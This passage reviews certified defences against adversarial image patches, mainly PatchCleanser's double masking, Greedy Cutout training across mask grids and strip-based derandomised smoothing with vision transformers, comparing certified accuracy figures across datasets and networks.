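For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (2022) removes the need to estimate the patch's size. The defence draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and masks one side of a line at a time. If a line doesn't cross the patch, masking the side that contains the patch hides all of it, whatever its size or shape. These masks can be very large, but a detector can still find objects on the visible side, while a classifier may lose the one object it has to name. Patch size therefore remains a problem for classifiers. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), which proposes a defence that doesn't depend on patch size, still lists the need to know the size as a practical limitation of PatchCleanser.

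### Six rectangles that cover all the others

Xiang and colleagues also let the attacker choose the patch's shape, which could be any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, or at most 501 pixels. Thousands of rectangles qualify, from a 1×224-pixel line to a 22×22 square.

The defender doesn't need separate masks for each one, because a set of masks that covers a large rectangle also covers every smaller rectangle that fits inside it. Six large rectangles are enough. The table groups patches by height and gives the greatest width that the pixel limit allows in each group. The mask sizes and counts follow from the settings in the published code.

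| Patch height | Greatest width | Covering rectangle | Mask size | Number of masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5×224 | 36×224 | 7 |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12×83 | 43×114 | 35 |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23×38 | 54×69 | 42 |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39×20 | 70×51 | 42 |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84×12 | 115×43 | 35 |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224×5 | 224×36 | 7 |

The shortest patch in each group can be the widest. In the second group, a patch six pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide (501/6, rounded down). The tallest patch in that group is 12 pixels high, so a 12×83 rectangle can contain any patch in the group. The same argument works for every group, and together the groups include every possible height.

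The covering rectangles are larger than the patches they cover. The two longest have 1,120 pixels each, or 2.2% of the image, so the certificate also covers many patches that exceed the 1% limit. It covers the 23×23 patch that Xiang and colleagues use as their 1% square, since that patch fits inside the 23×38 rectangle.

This wider guarantee needs 168 masks instead of the usual 36, and 14,196 distinct pairs instead of 666. The code also contains an unused list of eight rectangles that together cover every rectangle of up to 2%, but the paper gives no results for it.

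### What the unknown shape costs

The next table gives the ViT's certified robust accuracy in the shape test and the two-patch test. Each figure is based on 500 images.

| Attacker | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

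Allowing any rectangle lowers certified accuracy by 18.4 points on ImageNet, 10.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNette. But clean accuracy on ImageNet rises from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues explain that a wrong dissenting label has to persist under more masks in the second round, so the defence returns fewer wrong labels.

The lack of training on strips may not explain the whole drop, because the strips also hide far more of the image than the square masks do. Even a network trained on strips would have much less of the image to work with. The published script for this test moves the masks in steps of 32 pixels, which gives seven masks for the 5×224 patch, each 36 pixels high. Two of them hide 32% of the image, while two masks from the 6×6 grid for a 1% square hide only about 12%. If the grid had six masks for the 5×224 patch, the formulas would make each one 41 pixels high, and two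 would hide 37%.

The attacker is also stronger, because an image now needs a proof against every rectangle in the set, including the square it faced before. The 18.4-point drop cannot be divided among the stronger attacker, the unfamiliar mask shapes and the use of about 21 times as many pairs, because all three changes were made together. Dividing it would require two more accuracies with the same 168 masks, one for a network trained without Cutout and one for a network trained on the six mask shapes. Square training would explain none of the drop if the second network also certified about 50% of ImageNet images, and most of it if that network certified 65%.

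No known study has reported either figure. Measuring the one without Cutout would require no new training, since the ImageNet weights are public. The script takes 11 to 12 hours on one GPU for each image set. Chiang and colleagues' shape test lacks the same controls.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the unfamiliar shape matters less than the hidden area. The ViT certified 49.8% of ImageNet images with the mask set that includes strips, and 46.1% with the square masks for a 64×64 patch, two of which together also hide up to 32% of the image. So the network did no worse with masks of mixed shapes than with squares that hide the same maximum area.

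However, only 91 of the 14,196 pairs in the rectangle set, those made of two full-length strips, hide more than 28% of the image. The set may therefore be an easier test than its worst pairs suggest, and the strips could still do extra harm. The comparison also uses only 500 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### Two patches at once

Against two patches, each mask is a pair of squares from the grid, so certification has to try up to four squares together. For K patches, it has to try up to 2K, with K to remove the patches in the first round and K to test the result in the second.

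There are 66,711 ways to choose up to four squares from a 6×6 grid. The published instructions use a 5×5 grid for this test, which reduces the number to 15,275 but enlarges each square from 56 to 63 pixels a side. The script repeats many combinations, so it makes 195,625 predictions for each image. Running it on 500 images takes about 100 hours on one GPU.

On ImageNet, the ViT certified 45.8% of images against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% patch. The attacker controls nearly the same number of pixels in both cases, but each attack can cover areas the other can't. Two small patches can cover opposite ends of an object, while one 32×32 patch can cover a solid block too large for two 23×23 patches to fill.

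The masks differ much more than the patches do, since four 63-pixel squares can hide 32% of the image, twice as much as the two 64-pixel squares used for the single patch. With the finer 6×6 grid, four squares would hide at most 25%, so some of the 17.4-point difference probably comes from the coarser grid, which was used to save computation. The network was also trained with only two square masks per image, so four separate squares were new to it. As with the rectangles, there is no matched network to show how much that mattered. The accuracy is still close to the 46.1% for the two 90-pixel squares, which also hide 32%.

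*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which warns of a patched image instead of recovering its label. This weaker guarantee requires fewer hidden squares. HiCert checks one mask at a time, so two patches would require two hidden squares instead of four, and a strip-shaped patch would require one strip instead of two. HiCert can also certify an image when some masked copies get wrong labels, if the classifier's confidence in those labels is low. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, its certified accuracy is only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 9.1 points for the best earlier detection method. This smaller gap doesn't show that its network handles unfamiliar masks better, because HiCert guarantees only a warning.

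## Greedy Cutout: training on one mask grid and certifying on another

In 2023, Saha and colleagues trained the matched networks that Xiang and colleagues had left out. They trained each network with masks from either the 3×3 or the 6×6 grid and certified it with both. On ImageNet, networks trained and certified on different grids kept 54% to 72% of the improvement over Random Cutout that matching grids gave.

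They began by looking at images that failed certification. In some, the two masks hid the object completely, and no training can help with those. In others, much of the object was still visible, but a network trained with Random Cutout gave the wrong label. Greedy Cutout is meant to remove these avoidable errors by training a network on the masks under which it currently does worst.

### Searching for a damaging pair

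Given a training image x with true label y, the network F assigns probability p to y. The cross-entropy loss ℓ is −log p, which grows as p falls. The most damaging pair of masks is the one with the highest loss, and the only sure way to find it is to try every distinct pair, 45 for the 3×3 grid and 666 for the 6×6 grid. The network changes as it learns, so training has to repeat the search each time an image comes up.

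Greedy Cutout saves work by choosing one mask at a time:

- m₁ is the mask m in the set with the highest ℓ(F(x ⊙ m), y).
- m₂ is the mask m, other than m₁, with the highest ℓ(F(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m), y).

The network then trains on x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂, with y as the label. A k×k grid needs k² predictions for the first mask and k² − 1 for the second, for a total of 17 on the 3×3 grid and 71 on the 6×6 grid.

The search can miss the worst pair. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from its head or its hindquarters alone. Hiding either one barely raises the loss, so the first step may choose a mask somewhere else, in which case the search never tries hiding both together.

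Saha and colleagues also designed a multi-size version that trains on both grids at once. It relies on four 69-pixel masks exactly filling each 100-pixel mask, which splits the 36 small masks into nine separate groups of four. The search has four steps.

1. Try the nine large masks on the clean image and keep the one with the highest loss, A.
2. Try the four small masks that fill A and keep the worst, a.
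3. With a in place, try the nine large masks again and keep the worst, B.
4. With a still in place, try the four small masks that fill B and keep the worst, b.

The network trains on two copies of the image, one with A and B hidden and one with a and b hidden. The search takes 9 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 predictions. Saha and colleagues sometimes give 25, probably because one prediction is a repeat. Mask a lies inside A, so adding A to a produces the same image as A alone. The search picks B with only the small mask a in place, so A and B may not be the worst pair of large masks that includes A.

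| Search | Predictions per training image | Predictions over ten epochs of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 3×3 masks | 17 | 0.22 billion |
| Greedy, multi-size | 26 | 0.34 billion |
| Exhaustive, 3×3 masks | 45 | 0.59 billion |
| Greedy, 6×6 masks | 71 | 0.92 billion |
| Exhaustive, 6×6 masks | 666 | 8.7 billion |

These predictions come on top of ordinary training. Certification costs the same as before, because the search plays no part in it.

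All the networks started from publicly released weights and trained for ten more epochs, whichever masks they used. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for 3% patches on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

### Random masks from the right grid

The simplest kind of matched training picks two masks at random from the certification grid. Saha and colleagues tried this on a ResNet and a ViT, and overall it did no better than PatchCleanser's Random Cutout, whose 128-pixel squares match neither the 6×6 nor the 3×3 grid. With the 6×6 grid, Random Cutout certified more images in all ten comparisons (two networks on five image sets), by 0.6 to 6.2 percentage points. With the 3×3 grid, the two methods were within 1.7 points of each other, and random grid masks certified slightly more images for the ViT on three image sets.

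Mask size probably explains this. Networks trained on random pairs of the larger 3×3 masks also did better than those trained on random pairs of 6×6 masks in nine of ten comparisons using 6×6 certification, and tied in the other. A small mask in a random place often covers only background, while two large ones usually hide part of the object and give the network something to learn from.

For the ResNet, Saha and colleagues also tried Gutout, which uses Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, then masks the hottest regions. Gutout needs only four extra predictions per image. The table compares four ways of choosing masks by the ResNet's certified robust accuracy with the 6×6 grid. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on 3×3 masks, then after training on 6×6 masks.

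| How training picks the masks | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.1% / 49.0% | 77.4% / 73.8% | 52.0% / 48.9% | 55.7% / 50.4% |
| By heatmap | 50.5% / 49.3% | 79.1% / 76.2% | 55.1% / 51.7% | 54.4% / 49.5% |
| Greedy search | 55.0% / 57.6% | 84.1% / 84.9% | 60.2% / 61.8% | 64.1% / 69.5% |
| Exhaustive search | 54.9% / – | 84.0% / 85.1% | 60.1% / 62.5% | 62.6% / 69.3% |

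For this network, training on the 3×3 grid works better than training on the 6×6 grid used for certification when the masks are random or heatmap-guided. When the masks are chosen by searching for the highest loss, the 6×6 grid is better on every image set in the table that has figures for both grids.

The heatmap method beats random masks on most image sets but does much worse than the greedy search. Saha and colleagues expected this gap, because a heatmap does not account for the artificial edges that masks add.

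They describe exhaustive search as close to an upper bound on what any choice of masks can achieve. For the ResNet, it performed about as well as greedy search. But for the ViT with the 6×6 masks, exhaustive search did clearly worse than greedy search, reaching 89.5% compared with 91.8% on CIFAR-10, and 70.2% compared with 74.3% on CIFAR-100.

Perhaps the worst mask pairs tend to hide the whole object, so the network trains on images nobody could label. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) shows with a theoretical example that plain training on masked images can fail when no classifier labels every masked copy correctly. These two training runs may also simply have gone badly.

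### Crossing the grids

The next two tables contain the main transfer results, all from greedy search on a single grid. The first table covers certification with the 6×6 grid, so the networks trained on 3×3 masks are mismatched.

| Image set | Network | Random Cutout | Trained on 3×3 | Trained on 6×6 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 50.9% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 61% |
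| ImageNet | ViT | 58.1% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 54% |
| ImageNette | ResNet | 93.9% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 88% |
| ImageNette | ViT | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 77.8% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 87.9% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 110% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 52.6% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 69.1% | 74.2% | 74.3% | 98% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 55.5% | 64.1% | 69.5% | 61% |
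| SVHN | ViT | 67.5% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 61% |

For the ResNet on ImageNet, for example, the share is (55.0 − 50.9)/(57.6 − 50.9) = 4.1/6.7, or 61%.

For certification with the 3×3 grid, the networks trained on 6×6 masks are the mismatched ones.

| Image set | Network | Random Cutout | Trained on 3×3 | Trained on 6×6 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 45.8% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 72% |
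| ImageNet | ViT | 52.5% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 71% |
| ImageNette | ResNet | 91.6% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 106% |
| ImageNette | ViT | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 73.0% | 79.4% | 78.5% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 83.5% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 45.9% | 54.1% | 52.0% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 61.5% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 57% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 43.4% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 93% |
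| SVHN | ViT | 52.9% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 80% |

Every mismatched network certified more images than Random Cutout did and kept more than half of the matched gain. Averaged over the 20 comparisons, matched training gained 6.2 points and mismatched training 4.7, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over. Using the wrong grid reduced the gain by 1.5 points on average and by at most 5.4, for the ResNet on SVHN.

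The ViT generally depends less on mask training than the ResNet, but its gains transferred no better. Across all comparisons for each model, the ViT kept 73% of the matched gain and the ResNet kept 78%.

Saha and colleagues write in a caption that greedy search over the 6×6 masks took too much computation to run on ImageNet, but they report ImageNet accuracies for it. They almost certainly meant exhaustive search over those masks, which needs more than nine times as many predictions and whose ImageNet entries are missing. If they did not, the matched accuracies of 57.6% and 63.8% would need another explanation, and all four ImageNet shares depend on networks trained with greedy search.

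### Large to small and small to large

On the CIFAR datasets, the ViT keeps nearly all of its gain, or exceeds it, when trained on large masks and certified on small ones, but keeps only about 60% when trained on small masks and certified on large ones. We might expect this asymmetry, since every 69-pixel mask lies inside a 100-pixel one. On ImageNet and SVHN, however, training on small masks transfers better to large masks than the reverse. Image resolution can't explain the difference, because SVHN's images are as small as CIFAR's.

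Two small masks side by side can stand in for a larger one. Two 69-pixel masks placed 62 pixels apart hide a block of 131×69 pixels, wider than a 100-pixel mask but not as tall. Random picks rarely produce such a block over the object, but a search can choose it whenever it does the most damage.

The SVHN results are consistent with this explanation. Certified with the 3×3 grid, the ResNet reached only 33.9% after training on random 6×6 masks, well below the 43.4% of Random Cutout, but 52.7% after greedy search over the same masks. Switching from random to greedy masks raised the ViT from 42.2% to 60.6%. Training on small masks therefore transferred well to large ones only when greedy search chose the masks.

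For the ViT on CIFAR-10, training on 3×3 masks gave better results than training on 6×6 masks, even when certification used the 6×6 grid. The margin with greedy search was 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, which could be chance. But the 3×3 masks also did better with random picks (88.3% against 86.0%) and with exhaustive search (92.2% against 89.5%). On CIFAR-100, they were ahead by over three points with both of those methods and behind by 0.1 with greedy search. For this network on small images that have been enlarged, the larger 3×3 masks seem to be at least as good for training, whichever grid the defender plans to certify on.

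The other two results at or above 100% are on ImageNette, where a tenth of a percentage point is about four images. They show only that the grid made no measurable difference there.

### How much the baseline matters

These shares measure how much of greedy search's advantage over Random Cutout remains when the grid changes, so they exclude the gain from Random Cutout itself. Saha and colleagues did not report results for networks with no mask training, but Xiang and colleagues did, for the same patch size on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Relative to those networks, training on the 3×3 masks and certifying with the 6×6 grid gives 92% to 103% of the gain from matched training. The ResNet on SVHN, for example, rises from 0.9% with no mask training to 64.1% with mismatched training and 69.5% with matched training.

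This calculation is rough because it combines results from two research groups. It suggests that a defender who has done no mask training would get most of the benefit from training on either grid, with the choice of grid making a difference of only a few points.

Saha and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars, but comparing the two groups' results also gives some idea of how much accuracy varies between training runs. Both groups trained a ResNet and a ViT with Random Cutout. Their certified accuracies agree to within 1.3 points on every image set except SVHN, where Xiang and colleagues reported 65.3% for the ResNet and 71.7% for the ViT, while Saha and colleagues got 55.5% and 67.5%.

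A gap of nearly ten points is larger than the loss from mask mismatch that the SVHN results are supposed to measure. With the higher baseline, the ResNet trained on 3×3 masks would be 1.2 points worse than Random Cutout, and its share of the gain kept would be about −29%. The ViT's share would be 34% instead of 61%. Saha and colleagues' own baseline is fairer, since it presumably shares their training settings. But the SVHN shares depend heavily on the choice of baseline, even though SVHN has the largest gains.

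The ImageNet shares are more reliable. Using Xiang and colleagues' 59.0% as the baseline for the ViT lowers its share with the 6×6 grid from 54% to 46%. If Saha and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images, the choice of test images makes each accuracy uncertain by only about 0.4 points. With the 6×6 grid, both networks' accuracy is 2.6 points lower with the mismatch, so the sample of images is unlikely to explain the drop. A second training run of each network would show whether the drop comes from chance in training.

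### Training on both grids

The multi-size version doesn't require choosing a grid in advance, and Saha and colleagues use it for their main results. With the 6×6 grid, the ViT reaches 62.3% on ImageNet, up from 58.1% with Random Cutout. This is also the headline result of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. That accuracy is 1.5 points below the same network trained on 6×6 masks alone, but the multi-size version needs only a little over a third of the search computation.

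| Network, certification grid | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 3×3 | 93.7% | 51.2% | 79.2% | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet, 6×6 | 95.6% | 56.6% | 84.3% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| ViT, 3×3 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| ViT, 6×6 | 97.3% | 62.3% | 92.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

With the 3×3 grid, networks trained on both grids do as well on average as those trained on 3×3 masks alone. With the 6×6 grid, they trail networks trained on 6×6 masks alone by 0.7 points on average and by 2.0 at worst, for the ResNet on SVHN. Training on both grids therefore avoids most of the drop caused by training on one grid and certifying on another. Some of the benefit might come from the extra data, because each training image supplies two masked copies instead of one.

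Extra copies alone don't seem to be enough, though. When Saha and colleagues trained the ResNet on random masks from both grids, which also doubles the number of copies, it reached 50.3% on ImageNet with the 6×6 grid, compared with 49.1% and 49.0% for random masks from one grid. The searched masks from both grids gave 56.6%.

### Grids that training never used

Saha and colleagues also certified the multi-size ViT with 4×4 and 5×5 grids, on which it had not been trained. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and plotted the accuracies without listing them. On all three datasets, the network certified more images than its Random Cutout counterpart with both grids, and accuracy rose as the grid became finer. For comparison, its lead on ImageNet was 5.2 points with the 3×3 grid and 4.2 points with the 6×6 grid, the two used in its training.

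A defender can use one network with the 4×4, 5×5 and 6×6 grids, and so can trade accuracy against speed after training. The 4×4 grid needs about a fifth as many predictions as the 6×6 grid, and the 5×5 grid needs about half as many.

This is a fairly mild test of transfer, because the masks are 85 pixels wide in the 4×4 grid and 76 in the 5×5 grid, both between the 69 and 100 pixels used in training. The positions differ more from training than the sizes do. Along each axis, the training masks start at pixels 0, 31, 62, 93, 124 and 155, while the 5×5 grid's masks start at 0, 38, 76, 114 and 148, so most of their edges fall in positions not used in training. The ViT evidently did not depend on edges being exactly where they were in training.

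Saha and colleagues tested nothing outside the training range, such as squares wider than 100 pixels, long strips or sets of four masks. They also trained no network on the 4×4 or 5×5 masks, so the share of the gain kept on those grids is unknown.

The 2023 tables remain the only known results for networks trained on one mask grid and certified on another. Later papers have used Greedy Cutout or trained on certification masks without repeating that comparison. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned multi-label image classifiers with both Random Cutout and Greedy Cutout. Saxena and colleagues retrained traffic-sign networks on masked images, with one run per setting. Lyu and colleagues used PatchCleanser and an older defence, PatchGuard, as baselines.

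### Smaller patches and the ViT's vanishing gain

By the usual formulas, a 1% patch on ImageNet requires 90-pixel masks in the 3×3 grid and 56-pixel masks in the 6×6 grid, and a 2% patch requires 96- and 64-pixel masks. Saha and colleagues describe training only with the 100- and 69-pixel masks and mention no separate training for each patch size, so they probably used one network for all three sizes. If so, their results for 1% and 2% patches also test certification with masks that differ from those used in training.

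These experiments include a third network, ConvNeXt, which is purely convolutional but borrows from the design of vision transformers. The table shows the gain in certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points, from training with multi-size Greedy Cutout instead of Random Cutout.

| Network | Certification grid | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3×3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
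| ResNet | 6×6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 3×3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 6×6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| ViT | 3×3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| ViT | 6×6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Saha and colleagues note that their advantage grows with patch size. The growth is slight for the ResNet and ConvNeXt, but for the ViT almost all of the gain disappears with a 1% patch.

Smaller patches leave less room for improvement, because the masks hide less and the baseline's certified accuracy is higher. We can account for this by dividing each gain by the baseline's shortfall, the gap between its clean and certified accuracies. With the 6×6 grid, Greedy Cutout closes 19% of the ResNet's shortfall for 3% patches and 21% for 1% patches. It closes 16% and 18% for ConvNeXt, and 17% and 2% for the ViT. The smaller shortfall therefore does not explain why the ViT gains so much less against 1% patches.

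The range of mask sizes used in training doesn't fully explain the drop either. The 56-pixel masks are smaller than any used in training, but the 90-pixel masks are within the range, and the ViT's gain fell from 5.2 to 1.0 points with those as well. The ViT may have adapted more closely than the other networks to masks of particular sizes and positions. That would be hard to reconcile with its good results on the unseen grids, unless its lead there was also small.

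The gain does not collapse on CIFAR-10. With the 6×6 grid, the ViT gains 4.1 points for the 2.4% patch and 1.9 for the 0.4% patch, which are similar shares of the shortfall (38% and 35%). The problem on ImageNet may therefore be specific to that training run. Training a ViT on the masks for a 1% patch would help to settle this. If it certified many more than 65.6% of ImageNet images against such a patch, the mismatch was to blame, but if it did no better, greedy search helps this network little when the masks are small.

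### Accuracy across the three networks

Saha and colleagues tested ConvNeXt only on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, and only with Random Cutout, random masks from both grids, and multi-size Greedy Cutout. They report no cross-grid results for it. The next table compares its certified robust accuracy with that of the other two networks, all with the 6×6 grid. Each cell shows the accuracy with Random Cutout, then with multi-size Greedy Cutout.

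| Image set and patch | ResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 59.2% → 63.9% | 63.1% → 66.5% | 65.2% → 65.6% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 50.9% → 56.6% | 55.0% → 59.4% | 58.1% → 62.3% |
| ImageNette, 3% | 93.9% → 95.6% | 96.5% → 97.4% | 96.6% → 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 77.8% → 84.3% | 82.8% → 87.3% | 87.9% → 92.0% |

The ResNet gains the most from Greedy Cutout in every row but still has the lowest certified accuracy. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a ViT with Random Cutout certifies more images than a ResNet with Greedy Cutout, so switching from the ResNet to the ViT helps more than improving the training masks. With Greedy Cutout, ConvNeXt overtakes the ViT on ImageNet at 1% because the ViT gains so little there.

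Greedy Cutout lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, measured with the defence in place, by 0.3 to 0.7 points for the ResNet, 0.8 to 1.4 for ConvNeXt and 1.1 to 1.6 for the ViT, depending on the patch and the grid. On CIFAR-100 the loss is at most 1 point, and on the other three image datasets clean accuracy changes by at most 0.4 points in either direction.

The loss of clean accuracy matters most where the gain in certified accuracy is small. With the 6×6 grid and a 1% patch on ImageNet, the ViT loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.4 points of certified accuracy. With a 3% patch, it loses 1.1 points and gains 4.2. Saha and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the multi-size version, so it is unknown how single-grid training affects clean accuracy, with matched or mismatched masks.

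## Smoothed classifiers: one trained strip width, many patch sizes

Double masking hides a small part of the image and checks whether the label stays the same. Levine and Feizi's defence instead hides almost everything, classifies the small part that remains, and repeats this for every position of the visible part. It then outputs the most common label. A patch of a given size can overlap only some of the visible parts, so a large enough lead over the other labels proves that no patch of that size can change the output. One trained network can be certified this way against patches of many sizes, but in the defence's most common form the certificate depends heavily on the patch's shape.

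### Counting the strips

An ablation is a copy of the image in which only a strip or block stays visible. In column smoothing, the visible part is a vertical strip b pixels wide and as tall as the image. The strip can start at any column and wraps around from the right edge to the left, so a 224-pixel-wide image has 224 ablations. A base classifier labels each ablation, and each label counts as one vote. The method is called derandomised smoothing because it has few enough ablations to count every vote, whereas earlier smoothing defences estimated the vote from random samples.

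Suppose a patch is p pixels wide and its left edge is at column i, so it covers columns i to i + p − 1. A strip that starts at column x covers columns x to x + b − 1. The two overlap when x lies between i − b + 1 and i + p − 1, which leaves

Δ = p + b − 1

starting columns at which the strip meets the patch. All other strips show exactly the same pixels as before, so their votes can't change. On each affected strip, the worst the attacker can do is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if

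(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2(p + b − 1).

In a 224-pixel-wide image with 19-pixel strips, a 32×32 patch meets 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes. If only two classes get votes, the winning class needs at least 163 of the 224. If the other votes are scattered over many classes, 120 votes are enough as long as no rival has more than 19.

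With strips, the patch's width matters only after the base classifier has voted, so a defender can use the same 224 votes to check every patch size. With double masking, to certify against a larger patch, the defender has to build larger masks and classify hundreds of new masked copies. If the winning class leads by 130 strip votes, for example, the image is certified against all patches up to 46 pixels wide. Even a unanimous vote can't certify an image against a patch wider than 93 pixels, because the lead would have to exceed 224 votes.

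The condition assumes that every affected strip originally voted for the winner. Metzen and Yatsura tightened it by using the actual votes. For each patch position, their certifier sets aside the affected votes and requires the winner's lead among the rest to exceed the number set aside. An affected strip that voted for the winner can lower the lead by two votes, but one that voted for a third class can lower it by only one. A strip that voted for the runner-up can't lower it at all, because the attacker can't make that vote any worse. On their BagCert classifier, this raised certified robust accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet, with no retraining. The argument holds for strips too, so certified accuracies based on the simpler condition are probably a little too low.

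### One network against several patch sizes

Training also does not depend on the patch. Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablated images with a fixed strip width, and trained a new network for each width they compared. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best width did not seem to depend on the patch size. They concluded that one trained model could defend against "a broad class of patch attacks".

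Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the certificate and replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for 30 more epochs on 19-pixel strips. The table pairs each transformer with a convolutional network of similar or larger size. Each row reports results for a single network certified on ImageNet against all three patch sizes.

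| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| ViT-Small | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
| ViT-Base | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

Certified accuracy falls by 7 to 10 points as the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image. Only the vote lead required for certification changes, from more than 82 to more than 114. The strips are the same for every patch size, so the drop can't come from a mismatch with training.

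PatchGuard, an older defence, instead has the patch size built in. Its version for 1% patches certifies 32.3% of images against 1% patches and none against 2% patches. The version for 3% patches works against 1%, 2% and 3% patches, but certifies only 19.7% of images at each size.

On CIFAR-10, with 4-pixel strips on the original 32×32 images, the differences between networks are smaller. ViT-Base certifies 78.1% of images against 2×2 patches and 67.6% against 4×4 patches, while Wide ResNet-101 certifies 73.9% and 62.0%.

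This flexibility comes with lower certified accuracy. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, ViT-Base with strips certifies 38.3% of images. PatchCleanser's ViT certifies 62.1%, and still certifies 46.1% when its masks are sized for a patch four times as large. A defender who badly overestimates the patch size would therefore lose less certified accuracy by using double masking than by switching to strips.

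Voting over 224 strips is also slow, so Salman and colleagues tried using only every fifth or tenth strip. This makes the certificate less sensitive to small changes in patch size. With a spacing of s, their certifier seems to count (p + b − 1)/s affected strips, rounded up. The formula printed in their appendix omits b, but the reported accuracies fit only if b is included. With every tenth 19-pixel strip, the count is five for both a 23-pixel patch and a 32-pixel patch, and ViT-Base certifies 36.9% of images against either. With all the strips, it certifies 43.8% against the smaller patch and 38.3% against the larger.

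### Certifying with wider strips than in training

The strip width can still differ between training and certification. Salman and colleagues took the networks trained on 19-pixel strips and certified them with strips 25 and 37 pixels wide. The table shows certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet, and clean accuracy at the narrowest and widest strip widths.

| Base classifier | Certified, 19-pixel strips | Certified, 25-pixel strips | Certified, 37-pixel strips | Clean, 19 → 37 |
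|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.8% | 20.0% | 18.6% | 50.6% → 54.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 22.9% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 52.3% → 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 51.5% → 57.8% |
| ViT-Small | 31.6% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 63.5% → 67.1% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 28.1% | 29.1% | 28.8% | 61.4% → 67.2% |
| ViT-Base | 38.3% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 69.3% → 73.2% |

Almost doubling the strip width raises clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points but changes certified accuracy by at most 1.2 points, because two effects roughly cancel. A wider strip shows more of the object, so more votes are correct, but the patch overlaps 68 strips instead of 50, so the required lead rises from more than 100 votes to more than 136.

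From this table alone, the ResNets seem to handle the change as well as the transformers do. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless, because a network trained on the wider strips might have done much better. Salman and colleagues also ran that control for ResNet-50 and ViT-Small, using the same strip width for training and certification and repeating this for a range of widths.

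ResNet-50 reached 27% when trained and certified with 37-pixel strips, its best width. When trained on 19-pixel strips but certified with 37-pixel ones, it reached only 19.0%, about 8 points lower. ViT-Small reached 31.6% when trained and certified with 19-pixel strips, and its best result at any matched width was only 1.3 points higher, at about 33%. When trained on 19-pixel strips but certified with 37-pixel ones, it reached 30.7%, so the mismatch lowered its result by little more than 2 points at most. Salman and colleagues did not certify a network with no training on strips, so the share of the gain from strip training that either network kept under the mismatch is unknown.

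The control also narrows the gap between architectures. ViT-Small leads ResNet-50 by 13 points with the standard 19-pixel strips, but by only 6 when each model uses its best width. More than half of the transformer's 13-point lead therefore comes from using a strip width that suits ResNet-50 badly.

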